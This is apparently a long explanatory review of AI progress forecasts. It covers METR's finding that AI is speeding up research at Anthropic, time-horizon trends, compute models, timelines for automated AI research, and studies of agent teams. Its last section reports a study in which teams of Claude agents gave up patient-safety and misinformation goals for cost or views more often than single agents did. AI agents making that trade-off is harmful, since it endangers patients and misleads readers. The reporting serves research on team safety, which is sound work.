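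Outsiders can't check much of METR's reasoning. Anthropic gave METR data on training, computing power, staff and unreleased models, along with its own analyses of how much AI speeds up its work. METR also interviewed about 15 employees. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information before publication, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

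METR could share its main conclusions freely, so the redactions mainly hide the evidence behind them. It included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Publishing everything might not settle the matter, because METR says much of the redacted evidence could be read in more than one way. The result is somewhat more credible because the team hadn't expected to find a substantial acceleration, according to Mowshowitz, and because METR took no payment from Anthropic, although it did receive free use of Anthropic's models.

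Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Progress must be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and AI must be a plausible cause. Shortly before the assessment came out, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks Anthropic has already met it. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and saw only the public version. In its separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

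## Forecasts of how fast agents will improve

If METR's latest doubling time holds, the time horizon of the best public models will grow from 27 hours in November 2026 to 270 hours (nearly seven weeks of full-time human work) in November 2027. At the average doubling time since 2019, it will reach 270 hours in September 2028. Dates for a second and third tenfold gain are much less certain, because small changes in the pace of growth add up over time.

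### Dates for the next tenfold gain

The table counts from 20 November 2026, when Kinniment and colleagues published the 27-hour figure.

| Doubling time | One working month (167 hours) | Tenfold gain (270 hours) | When this doubling time would be right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 196 days | April 2028 | September 2028 | The speed-up since 2024 was a one-off, and growth returns to its average since 2019 |
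| 131 days | October 2027 | January 2028 | Growth slows a little, to its average since 2023 |
| 3.6 months | September 2027 | November 2027 | Whatever drove recent growth continues, or something replaces it |

Malo, Yu and Qiu (2026), in *The Customer Is the Builder*, calculate a doubling time of 129 days since 2023, almost the same as METR's 131. They used METR's data, so the match confirms the arithmetic but adds no new evidence about agents.

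The dates also depend on the starting point. If the true time horizon in November was 12 hours instead of 27, agents would reach 270 hours about four months later at the fastest doubling time. All these dates are for METR's tests. In OpenAI's records, the time horizon was roughly 2 hours 13 minutes in October, so a tenfold gain would bring it to about 22 hours. Naam argues that the gap between tests and real work is widening.

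### Training compute and algorithms

AI companies improve their models partly by using more training compute, meaning computing power for training, and partly by finding algorithms that get more out of it. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, multiply the two together to get "effective compute", and link it to the time horizon by

growth in time horizon = 0.454 × (growth in training compute + growth from algorithms)

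where each growth rate is the yearly change in the natural logarithm. To estimate the 0.454, they compared large and small models from the same family, Meta's Llama 3.1 or Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Models in a family share the same algorithms but differ in training compute. With the algorithms held fixed, ten times as much training compute gives a time horizon about 2.8 times as long.

They then worked backwards from METR's results and found that better algorithms had multiplied effective compute by about 3.5 a year. This figure is very rough, with a 95% interval from about 2 to 37. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) takes from their work an estimate that algorithms account for 46% of the growth in time horizons and training compute for the rest. He uses a range of 31% to 71% for the algorithms' share.

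A 46% share implies that training compute grew about 4.4-fold a year. If it still grows at that rate, a doubling time of 3.6 months would require algorithms to contribute a factor of about 36 a year, ten times the earlier rate. Ordinary improvements in algorithms are unlikely to have sped up that much. More likely, the same compute lengthens time horizons more when it is used for reinforcement learning than for ordinary training. The comparison of Llama and Qwen models could not show this effect.

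Slower growth in compute would also slow progress in algorithms, because researchers need compute to test new ones. The 46% share therefore doesn't mean that time horizons would keep growing at 46% of their old rate if training compute stopped growing. In the model of Whitfill and colleagues, progress in algorithms eventually grows in proportion to the compute available for experiments. If compute for training and experiments grows half as fast, so does the time horizon. A doubling time of 3.6 months would become 7.2 months, and a tenfold gain would take two years. When the model also includes the number of human researchers, growth falls by about 45% instead of 50%.

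OpenAI's spending forecasts, as reported in 2025, imply that its compute will grow more slowly from about 2028. Whitfill and colleagues calculate that this would delay a one-month time horizon from 2029 to 2033. At an 80% success rate, the delay would be seven years. Delays are longer for longer tasks and higher success rates because agents reach them later, so more of the growth falls in the slow period. There is also some evidence in the data that extra compute lengthens the time horizon less and less. If so, even a one-week horizon would be delayed by seven years instead of two.

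However, time horizons have doubled faster than every seven months, the rate these dates assume. Starting from 27 hours, a time horizon that doubled only every 196 days would still reach one month by April 2028, around when the slowdown would begin. The slowdown may therefore come too late to have much effect on the next tenfold gain, but it is more likely to affect the one after that.

### Whether reinforcement learning gave a single push

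Progress sped up in 2024. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that growth on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) became 90% faster in April of that year, and growth in METR's time horizons became 40% faster in October. Reasoning models arrived at around the same time, and companies put more compute into reinforcement learning.

A company that spends 1% of its training compute on reinforcement learning can increase that amount tenfold at little extra cost. Once the share is large, compute for reinforcement learning can only grow about as fast as the company's total compute. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, a LessWrong post, argues that reinforcement learning had almost reached the scale of pretraining, the first stage of training, with models such as Grok 4 and possibly GPT-5. If the speed-up from scaling reinforcement learning ended there, it would have brought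 the long-run trend forward by less than a year.

The results since then suggest a longer push. Starting from GPT-4's time horizon of 3.5 minutes in March 2023, a doubling time of 196 days would have given a horizon of about seven hours by November 2026. The actual figure of 27 hours is about two doublings higher, which puts agents roughly 13 months ahead of the old trend. This comparison is rough because METR used different tasks to measure the starting and ending horizons. A 13-month push could also still be a one-off.

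The companies may also have benefited from reinforcement learning at different times. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024, nostalgebraist responds to recent evidence of faster progress at Anthropic by pointing out that OpenAI's ECI scores began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. Each company sped up once, and the best score overall did not speed up twice. Anthropic's speed-up could therefore come from its late adoption of large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, rather than from AI doing AI research. If so, it gives little reason to expect another speed-up.

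### OpenAI's pretraining record

In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next word or part of a word in a huge collection of text. Its loss, or log-perplexity, measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen. In November 2026, OpenAI published the loss of 13 of its models since GPT-3.5, measured on the company's own code.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to these results. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. If loss is measured in natural logarithms, a fall of 0.156 means that the probability a model gives the correct next token is about 17% higher on average. By these lines, loss fell more in the nine months after February than in the previous three years.

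Time horizons do not follow loss closely. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. Yet METR estimates that the time horizon grew 61-fold between GPT-4 and GPT-5. Nearly all of that gain must have come after pretraining, mainly from reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss curve and noted that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning at all.

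A sevenfold speed-up in loss is therefore no reason to expect time horizons to grow seven times as fast. The ECI shows no matching break in 2026. To explain the gap, METR offered the hypothesis on 5 December that models may differ in how much they gain from writing longer outputs, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

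The fall in loss could also be a one-off. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), another LessWrong thread, argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, fixed the problem in early 2026 and then applied two years of accumulated research at once. That would explain a sudden fall even if AIs did none of the research. It would also make the new rate temporary, since the company can apply the backlog only once.

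Mowshowitz reports that Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact, and that OpenAI admits it had little unseen text to test on. Changing how text is split into tokens can also change the loss without changing how well a model predicts, but OpenAI's change between GPT-4 and GPT-4o came in 2024, so it can't explain a break in February 2026.

### AI that speeds up AI research

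Better agents could speed up the research that produces the next agents. METR has estimated that Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as before, mainly because of AI, but Anthropic withheld most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

Cotra calculates how much AI would have to speed up researchers' work for overall progress to double. Researchers improve algorithms, but progress also comes from extra training compute, so algorithms would have to improve more than twice as fast, perhaps 2.5 to 3 times. She uses a range of two to three times to allow for uncertainty. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally and only labour speeds up, it has to speed up by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so she estimates that labour would have to speed up around ten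 times to double progress today.

Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, which is close. But in August, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt privately estimated that AI was speeding up AI research labour by only 1.7 times. Three months of better models can hardly explain such a large difference. Either labour estimates were much too low, METR's estimate for Anthropic is too high, or labour matters more to progress than Cotra's calculation assumes.

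Progress can keep accelerating without more compute only if each improvement in AI produces enough extra research to make the next one come sooner. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) concludes from METR's estimate that AI will automate AI research sooner than he had thought. He is less sure that progress would then keep accelerating. If extra labour has already doubled the pace, a shortage of compute for experiments can't be a strict limit yet, but he thinks it could become one later.

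Tadepalli's economic model makes the conditions more exact. AI has to take over a growing share of research tasks and do more of this work with each unit of compute. If it does only some of the tasks, however efficiently, the people doing the rest limit the pace of research. Even if AI can do many tasks, a fixed stock of computers limits how much work it can do when it uses compute inefficiently.

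He uses METR's time horizons to estimate how fast AI takes over tasks. Based on the lengths of METR's tasks, he calculates that each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the research work that people still do. A tenfold gain would automate about 95% of it, or between 70% and 99% across his range of assumptions. These figures assume that a task's length alone determines whether an agent can do it and that the tasks in METR's tests resemble AI research. OpenAI's records give reason to doubt both assumptions.

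In 49% of 200,000 simulations, both conditions held and progress kept accelerating by itself. Tadepalli says 49% is not the probability of this happening, because he chose the inputs to cover the published estimates. More usefully, he found that knowing the exact growth rate of time horizons would remove almost none of the uncertainty, while knowing how fast AI is becoming more efficient would remove 45% of it. METR's trend is therefore poor evidence for or against runaway progress, even if it correctly predicts the next tenfold gain.

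### Exponential growth or faster

Some forecasters expect time horizons to grow faster than exponentially, with each doubling taking less time than the last. They expect this partly because they think AI will speed up research, and partly because very long tasks may not be much harder than long ones. If large projects are made up of smaller tasks, as Cotra argues, an agent that can reliably do several weeks of work might need little further improvement to do a year's. In that case the time horizon could rise sharply without a similar rise in ability, and it would stop being a useful measure. One of her colleagues at METR has proposed instead measuring a task by how long a large team of people would take to do it.

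There are also reasons to expect slower growth, including a shortage of compute and the end of easy gains from reinforcement learning. The next table starts with a doubling time of 3.6 months and shows what happens if each doubling takes 10% less or 10% more time than the one before. The 10% is only an illustration.

| Gain from 27 hours | Each doubling 10% shorter | Constant 3.6 months | Each doubling 10% longer |
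|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times (270 hours) | October 2027 | November 2027 | January 2028 |
| 100 times (about 16 working months) | May 2028 | November 2028 | July 2029 |
| 1,000 times (about 13 working years) | November 2028 | November 2029 | August 2031 |

The choice moves the first tenfold gain by a few months and the third by almost three years. If every doubling took 10% less time than the last, the doubling times would add up to only 36 months, after which the time horizon would be infinite. An infinite time horizon makes sense for an agent that could complete tasks of any length.

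Past results don't clearly show whether progress keeps accelerating or jumped once to a faster exponential. In its April study of whether progress had sped up, Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to the early part of several records and checked how well each predicted later results, mainly those up to six months ahead. Across the records that showed a speed-up, the best fit was a curve with a break at the arrival of reasoning models. For time horizons, that means a jump to a faster exponential rather than constant acceleration. But several accelerating curves also did well, and Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate.

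A longer record would be more useful than another six months of results for telling the three cases in the table apart. After six months, the cases give time horizons between about 83 and 90 hours, and the uncertainty interval around a single model's time horizon is many times wider than that range.

### The AI Futures Project's model

The AI Futures Project, the research group behind *AI 2027*, builds its forecasts around a milestone called the Automated Coder. This is an AI so useful for programming that the leading AI company would rather fire all its human software engineers than stop using it. The group's original model used METR's time horizons to estimate how much effective compute such an AI would need. It then simulated how fast companies would reach that amount, taking into account the effect of AI on their research.

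In August 2026, the group began to estimate the requirement from revenue and coding uplift as well. Coding uplift is how many times faster AI makes software engineers at the leading companies. The group added these measures because the time horizon has weaknesses that *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) calls "huge". Nobody knows how long a time horizon an Automated Coder would need, or whether any finite one would be enough. People also disagree about how far growth will exceed an exponential, which can lead to vastly different dates.

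A simple version of the uplift method needs three numbers. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the authors, puts today's uplift at 2, the uplift of an Automated Coder at 20 and the doubling time at five months. An uplift of 1 means no benefit, so the calculation doubles the uplift minus one, which has to rise from 1 to 19. That takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, so the Automated Coder would arrive in May 2028, counting from August 2026.

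The forecast date for the Automated Coder is sensitive to today's uplift, which is hard to measure. Kokotajlo treats 1.04, the bottom of the range in a METR experiment, as a rough lower bound. Starting there would delay the date to about May 2030. Starting from 4, the average answer in an Anthropic staff survey, would bring it forward to about September 2027. Forecasting from uplift avoids the need to define a year-long task, but people can still disagree about how much AI helps them now.

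The authors combine the three methods according to how much they trust each one. The table shows how two of their median dates for the Automated Coder changed. A median date is the date by which the forecaster gives the milestone a 50% chance of arriving.

| Forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| Before April 2026 | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

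*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) explains the large change in April. Because of METR's new results, Kokotajlo and Lifland shortened their median estimates of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months, respectively. Kokotajlo was also impressed by Claude Opus 4.6, so he cut the 80% time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one. At a constant four-month doubling time, that cut alone brings his date forward by about six months.

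The August medians are highly uncertain. Lifland gave a 10% chance that the Automated Coder would arrive by June 2027, and a 10% chance that it would not arrive by October 2070. The authors found it encouraging that their three methods gave similar dates. The agreement is somewhat reassuring, although all three methods feed into the same model of how companies accumulate effective compute.

METR's assessment of Anthropic then led to another large change. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that AI is speeding up progress at Anthropic by a factor of 1.7. Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had given less than a 4% chance of such a large effect by November. The group now thinks that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will probably arrive during 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. At that stage, a company would rather rely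 on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Kokotajlo had previously given a 50% chance of reaching this stage before 2029.

The group reached its new dates in several ways. Extending the trend in how much work AI automates at Anthropic leads to late 2027, and extending staff reports of their own speed-up leads to mid-2028. When the group kept only the simulations that matched a 1.7-fold speed-up in November, the median date was February 2027. The median was later when the simulations also had to match a 1.2-fold speed-up in May, because those that matched both showed slower growth than is typical.

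Most of these results rely on data from Anthropic or on METR's estimate for the company, so they are less independent than they may appear. If METR's estimate is too high, many of the forecast dates are too early. Selecting simulations that match one surprising result also still relies on a model that had just failed to predict that result. The authors published quickly because they considered the matter urgent, and they warn of possible errors. They say they have not found a firm explanation for the model's error.

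### Slower forecasts

Other forecasters expect broad automation much later. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts and superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting contests) when AI will beat 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports median answers of 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, assuming that this happens before 2100.

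The AI Futures Project gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Its definition differs a little from the panel's, but not enough to explain a gap of about 20 years between their forecasts. The panel answered before METR's autumn results, which may have changed some minds. It also had to consider every occupation, so a single one that is hard to automate could delay its date by years.

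Even at a doubling time of 196 days, METR's time horizon would double more than 40 times by 2050, so growth at that slower rate can't easily explain the panel's dates. Someone who chooses 2050 must expect the growth to stop or slow sharply, or think that long software tasks are a poor guide to the hardest professional work. Epoch AI's staff tasks give some support to the second view, because agents did most of each job but produced nothing that Epoch's managers would have accepted unchanged.

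In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) disagree with the fastest forecasts for a different reason. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and call it transformative, but they argue that people and organisations will determine how quickly its effects occur. Before it can use a more capable agent, a company may have to change who approves work, who is responsible for mistakes and how staff check results. These changes don't necessarily take less time when the agent's time horizon grows tenfold.

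Kapoor and colleagues also see a "growing chasm" between AI's results on tasks that are easy to check and on open-ended ones. If that is right, time horizons could reach 270 hours on schedule while agents remain poor at choosing research directions or managing people. They take automated AI research seriously but don't assume it leads to superintelligence. Their argument is mostly about how AI will affect society, so a tenfold gain in METR's time horizons by November 2027 wouldn't refute it. Evidence that organisations can hand over open-ended work to agents as quickly as models improve would count against it much more.

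AI researchers disagree about explosive growth. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 of them in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Those at universities were more sceptical than those at leading AI companies. Company researchers see unreleased models, but they also have more reason to believe in their employers' plans. The sample can't show how common either view is, because only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, and some were recruited for having written about the subject.

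### How earlier forecasts have done

Forecasters have tended to overestimate progress on coding tests and to underestimate revenue and AI's effect on research.

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked the numerical predictions in their own scenario. In February 2026, they estimated that progress was at about 65% of the predicted pace. With more data in July, they raised this to about 75%, and in August the group gave a range of 70% to 90%. At 75%, a year of progress in the scenario takes 16 months in reality.

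Coding scores were among the slowest to improve relative to predictions. *AI 2027* predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue grew slightly faster than predicted. Time horizons grew at 1.04 times the pace predicted by a central run of the group's 2025 model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve the group originally published, which contained an error.

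| Forecast | Predicted | Result | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% | Too fast |
| *AI 2027*, OpenAI's yearly revenue rate in 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion | Slightly too slow |
| Greenblatt, AI's speed-up of progress in 2026 | 1.15 to 1.3 times | About 1.7 times at Anthropic | Probably too slow |
| Cotra in January, time horizon at the end of 2026 | 24 hours | Up to 27 hours in November | Close |
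| Cotra in March, time horizon at the end of 2026 | Over 100 hours | Up to 27 hours in November | Too fast so far |

Greenblatt's forecast is harder to judge than it looks in the table. Mowshowitz lists him among the people surprised by METR's findings at Anthropic. But METR would not be surprised if overall progress there were only 1.3 times as fast as before. If AI caused 80% of that speed-up, AI alone would have made progress about 1.24 times as fast, which is within Greenblatt's range.

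Cotra's first forecast, made on 14 January 2026, had a median of 24 hours by the end of the year. She thought the older trend would lead to somewhat less than 20, but went higher because growth might have sped up. She put a 20% chance on less than about 15 hours and 20% on more than about 40. Seven weeks later, after METR put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, she wrote that the forecast looked "much too conservative" and that she now expected more than 100 hours.

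Cotra's January forecast has held up much better than her correction. She knew that the estimate for Opus 4.6 was noisy, but she thought a 24-hour time horizon was implausibly short after ten more months of fast progress. She also doubted that METR could measure such long time horizons. METR has since used different tasks, which may have lowered the November figure. To reach 100 hours by the end of December, the best public models would need almost two doublings in six weeks. At METR's latest rate, two doublings take about seven months.

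## Experiments with teams of agents working for one owner

On a fixed task, a team's advantage over a single agent seems to shrink as the single agent gets better, though the evidence for this is weaker than it first looks. On large programming jobs, the newest models still do better in teams, but at several times the cost. Teams also sometimes make less safe choices than a single agent, and better models haven't reliably eliminated that difference.

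### Teams and single agents on the same budget

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team. In an independent team, three agents work separately and the system joins their answers without comparing them. In a decentralised team, three agents debate for three rounds. In a centralised team, a coordinator divides the work among three agents and checks what they send back. A hybrid team is a centralised team whose members can also message each other directly.

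The researchers used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, of which GPT-5 was the strongest. Every agent had the same tools and instructions, and the single agent got about as many tokens as a whole team, so a team could outperform it only by using its tokens better. The table shows how far the best and worst teams scored above or below the single agent, averaged over the models.

| Test | Single agent's score | Best team | Worst team |
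|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp-Plus (finding facts across websites) | 31.8% | +9% | −35% |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line jobs) | 34.4% | +2% | −19% |
| Finance Agent (a junior analyst's questions) | 34.9% | +81% | +57% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 52.2% | −2% | −15% |
| PlanCraft (making items in Minecraft) | 56.8% | −39% | −70% |
| Workbench (email, calendars and other office work) | 62.9% | +6% | −11% |

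Averaged over all the tests and team structures, the teams did 0.3% worse than the single agent, but the results differed greatly between tasks. A question about a merger splits easily into parts, so one agent can read the regulatory news while another reads the company's filings and a third works out the effect on its operations. There is little to divide in making a diorite wall in Minecraft, which a single agent does in three turns by looking up the recipe, placing six blocks and making the wall. A centralised team gave the recipe and the inventory to separate agents, although looking up the recipe takes no time and every agent could already see the inventory. The team then used much of its budget on messages.

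The smaller differences in the table are unreliable. Kim and colleagues used only 20 tasks each from SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, so each result for a single model and team structure is uncertain by about 20 percentage points either way.

### Whether better models make teams unnecessary

Kim and colleagues fitted a formula to all 260 combinations of model, structure and test. It predicts a score from the model's general ability, the number of tools, the number of agents, the single agent's score and several measures of how the team works, such as how many messages it sends. In the formula, the benefit of adding agents depends on

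0.040 − 0.236 × s

where s is the single agent's score in standard deviations above the average. The benefit is zero when s is 0.17, which corresponds to a score of about 45%. Below that, extra agents help. Above it, the cost of coordinating them outweighs what they add.

Five of the six tests in the table fit this rule, all except Workbench. Kim and colleagues call the rule their most robust finding, but their own checks give it weaker support. The 260 results come from only six tests, so they aren't independent. After a correction for this, the 0.236 term is no longer statistically significant (p = 0.105). The effect of the single agent's score by itself remains significant, but it shows only that tasks easy for one agent tend to be easy for a team too. The 0.040 could also be zero or negative, which makes the exact 45% threshold doubtful.

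The formula predicts scores only modestly well. It explains about 37% of the variation in results the researchers held back for testing, and a version with only the model's ability, the number of tools and the number of agents explains 36%. It is better at predicting which structure will do best, and was right in 87% of held-back cases. But when Kim and colleagues tried it on three newer models, it predicted that the hybrid team would do best for all three and was wrong each time.

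Those three models, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, attempted BrowseComp-Plus. GPT-5.2 scored 45% alone, and its best team did 7% better. The Gemini models scored 36% and 34% alone, and their best teams did 39% and 41% better. A team again helped least where the single agent was strongest. However, all three models have the same general ability score, so we learn more from this result about how well a model suits a task than about what happens as models improve. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published a version of the study in 2026 as *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*. The evidence supports the title's claim that this can happen, but doesn't show that it generally will.

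### Tools and the spread of mistakes

Kim and colleagues also found that teams use their budget less efficiently on tasks with many tools. They attribute this to splitting a fixed budget, which leaves each agent too little to work with a complicated set of tools. This is plausible, but this effect, too, is no longer statistically significant after correcting for having only six tests. On Workbench, which has the most tools (16), the decentralised team did slightly better than the single agent.

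Mistakes spread most in independent teams, where no agent checks another's work. Kim and colleagues estimate that these teams amplified errors by a factor of 17.2, compared with 4.4 for centralised teams. These figures measure how much extra work mistakes caused during a run, and final results differed much less. Independent teams failed 63% of tasks and single agents failed 53%, so the teams failed about 1.2 times as often. Centralised teams failed about as often as single agents.

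A coordinator helped most by reducing how often agents forgot information. Agents in centralised teams left out something they had already established in 8% of cases, compared with 16% to 25% for single agents. But more communication did not always help. Misunderstandings and conflicts between agents accounted for 2% of errors in centralised teams and 12% in hybrid teams, where agents communicated with each other as well as with a coordinator.

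### Teams of newer models

In *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents*, Samway, D'souza and colleagues (2026) tested three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6: Sol (the strongest), Terra and Luna (the weakest). They used ProgramBench, a set of 200 programs that an agent can run but whose code it can't read. For each one, the agent has to write a new program that behaves the same way, and hidden tests check the result.

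Teams of Sol agents, usually a coordinator with four or five workers, scored higher than a single Sol agent. They also cost three to seven times as much and took longer, partly because the coordinator was often idle while its workers ran. The gains were largest on the easier programs, which doesn't fit well with the idea that teams help most where a single agent is weak.

Samway and colleagues did not give the single agent the same computing budget as the team. With several attempts or more time, the single agent might have closed some of the gap. Their results therefore show that using a team is one way to get a better result, but not whether it is the best use of a fixed amount of computing, which is the question Kim and colleagues studied.

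Most of the benefit came from planning. When workers only explored how the original program behaved, and the coordinator then wrote and tested all the code, the team scored as well as one that split every stage of the work among its agents, at half the cost. A team of sixteen Luna planners under a Sol coordinator came within 1.4 points of an all-Sol team and cost 70% less. But when Luna agents wrote code for the same coordinator, the team scored lower than Sol working alone.

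A team of Luna workers coordinated by Terra scored 10% below a single agent running Sol, a stronger model. With the same Luna workers, replacing a Luna coordinator with Terra raised the score by 21%, and replacing Terra with Sol raised it by another 15%. The coordinator seems to limit what a team can do, at least on this kind of task. Letting agents message each other while they worked made no clear difference to Sol and Terra teams, but it lowered Luna teams' scores by four to seven points.

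### A team of 1,024 agents

In *Agensh* (2026), Zhan, Song and colleagues at Microsoft Research had up to 1,024 agents work on one program. They used GPT-5.6 Sol and the five hardest programs in ProgramBench, with six hours for each and no internet access. The 1,024-agent team worked on pandoc, which converts documents between formats. The original pandoc has about 104,000 lines of code.

The agents divided up the work themselves, without a coordinator. Each agent read what the others had done, claimed a piece of work, wrote and tested it, and merged it into the shared code before claiming another. People supplied the goal, the software for sharing code and messages, and a set of instructions that was the same for every agent except for an ID number.

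| Agents | Tests passed, pandoc | Tests passed, average of five programs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33.9% | 19.3% |
| 8 | – | 20.7% |
| 32 | – | 26.5% |
| 128 | 50.9% | 28.8% |
| 1,024 | 55.1% | – |

A team of 1,024 agents working for six hours uses up to 6,144 agent-hours, compared with six for a single agent. The larger team passed 21 percentage points more of the tests, and only four of those points came from the last eightfold increase, from 128 to 1,024 agents. A copy of pandoc that fails 45% of its tests is also unfinished. But the large teams were much faster. The team of 128 passed 30% of pandoc's tests within half an hour, while eight agents needed an hour and a half and the single agent hadn't reached 30% after two hours.

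Larger teams organised themselves in more elaborate ways. In a team of 32, several agents approved a change to PHP, one of the five programs, before another agent found a case where it failed. The reviewers withdrew their approval, the agent that wrote the change fixed the fault, and they reviewed it again. In a team of 1,024, some agents specialised in merging other agents' work. An agent with finished code would contact several of them, hand the code to the first one that replied and cancel its other requests.

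Two projects in formalisation, which means rewriting mathematics so that a computer can check every proof, show roughly what teams of agents cost. *Automatic Textbook Formalization* (2026) puts the cost of formalising a textbook at $430,000 if none of the repeated input gets a discount. This is close to the price of a team of human experts and may be lower. About half of the input went to agents that the system aborted, many of them because of slow file access or a queue of code waiting to be merged. People fixed these problems in the software during the project, and the researchers think the same job could cost three to ten times less even without better models.

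In *Agent Hunt* (2026), four agents expanded a library of formal proofs from 19,000 lines to 121,000 in under three days for about $150. The two costs aren't directly comparable, because the four agents ran on flat-rate subscriptions and some wrote proofs far longer than necessary. Still, the comparison suggests that a small team is worth trying first.

### How agent teams fail

The best-known catalogue of team failures is in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025). Six experts studied records of seven systems working on more than 200 tasks. The catalogue lists 14 kinds of failure in three groups. The first group comes from the design of the system, such as when an agent ignores the task's requirements or repeats a step. The second arises between agents, such as when one ignores what another has told it. The third is failures in checking the work, such as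 when the team stops too early or approves a wrong answer.

These systems ran on older models such as GPT-4o, but several later studies have found the same kinds of failure in newer systems. In *Ask Your Advisor* (2026), where an agent can consult a stronger model, the most common causes of failure were ignoring another agent's input and faulty checking. Ignored input was much rarer on a customer-service test than on software repairs. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a forecasting team that talked a member out of a correct minority view, and another that gave a confident forecast because no later agent had checked whether the evidence was good.

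*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) examines teams in which each agent keeps private records. Three kinds of failure from the old catalogue, including a lost conversation history, don't arise in these teams. But new kinds do, such as when an agent never finds out that another has the ability the team needs.

None of these studies compares how often each kind of failure happens when old and new models are given the same team tasks. The closest evidence comes from work on faults in cloud computing systems. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) reports that the main kinds of failure in that work appeared in both weaker and stronger models. Better models might therefore fail less often but still in the same ways.

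Some failures in the older records had little to do with the agents' ability. Wang and colleagues found that a content filter had shut down the coordinator in 26 of 58 runs of one system, after which the surrounding software produced a final answer that no agent had written. Better software could prevent that without a better model. For the other failures, Wang and colleagues recommend an independent check of the evidence the team overlooked. Returning an agent to an earlier point would have fixed only 35 of the 95 failed runs they studied, because in most of the others the agent would have repeated the same bad plan.

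### Why a team can be less safe than one agent

In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave Claude models jobs with a safety goal and a business goal that couldn't both be met. In one job, agents had to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. Treating a patient costs $4,000 and discharging one costs $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 have sepsis, so the program has to treat at least 27, which brings the average cost to at least $1,445. In the other job, agents had to write a program that recommends 50 news articles with many views and almost no misinformation, but the most popular articles were mostly false.

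A single agent and a team of one coordinator and eight programmers did every job separately. The safety score is the share of sepsis cases caught or the share of recommended articles that aren't misinformation, depending on the job. The table shows how many percentage points lower the team scored than the single agent, and lists the models from most to least capable.

| Model | Sepsis | News |
|---|---|---|
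| Claude Mythos Preview | 59 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36 | 17 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 35 | 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | 14 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 | 15 |

More capable models had larger gaps on the sepsis job, but the most capable model had the smallest gap on the news job. Since the two goals conflict, a team with a lower safety score generally did better on cost or views. The gap therefore reflects a different trade-off between the goals more than poor programming.

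Srinivasan and colleagues suspected diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem for someone else. An agent in charge of one module might never run the whole program, or might see that the program misses sepsis cases and treat that as somebody else's job. To test this, they had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the record of every run and note whether any agent had tested the whole program, seen patients come to harm and tried to fix the problem.

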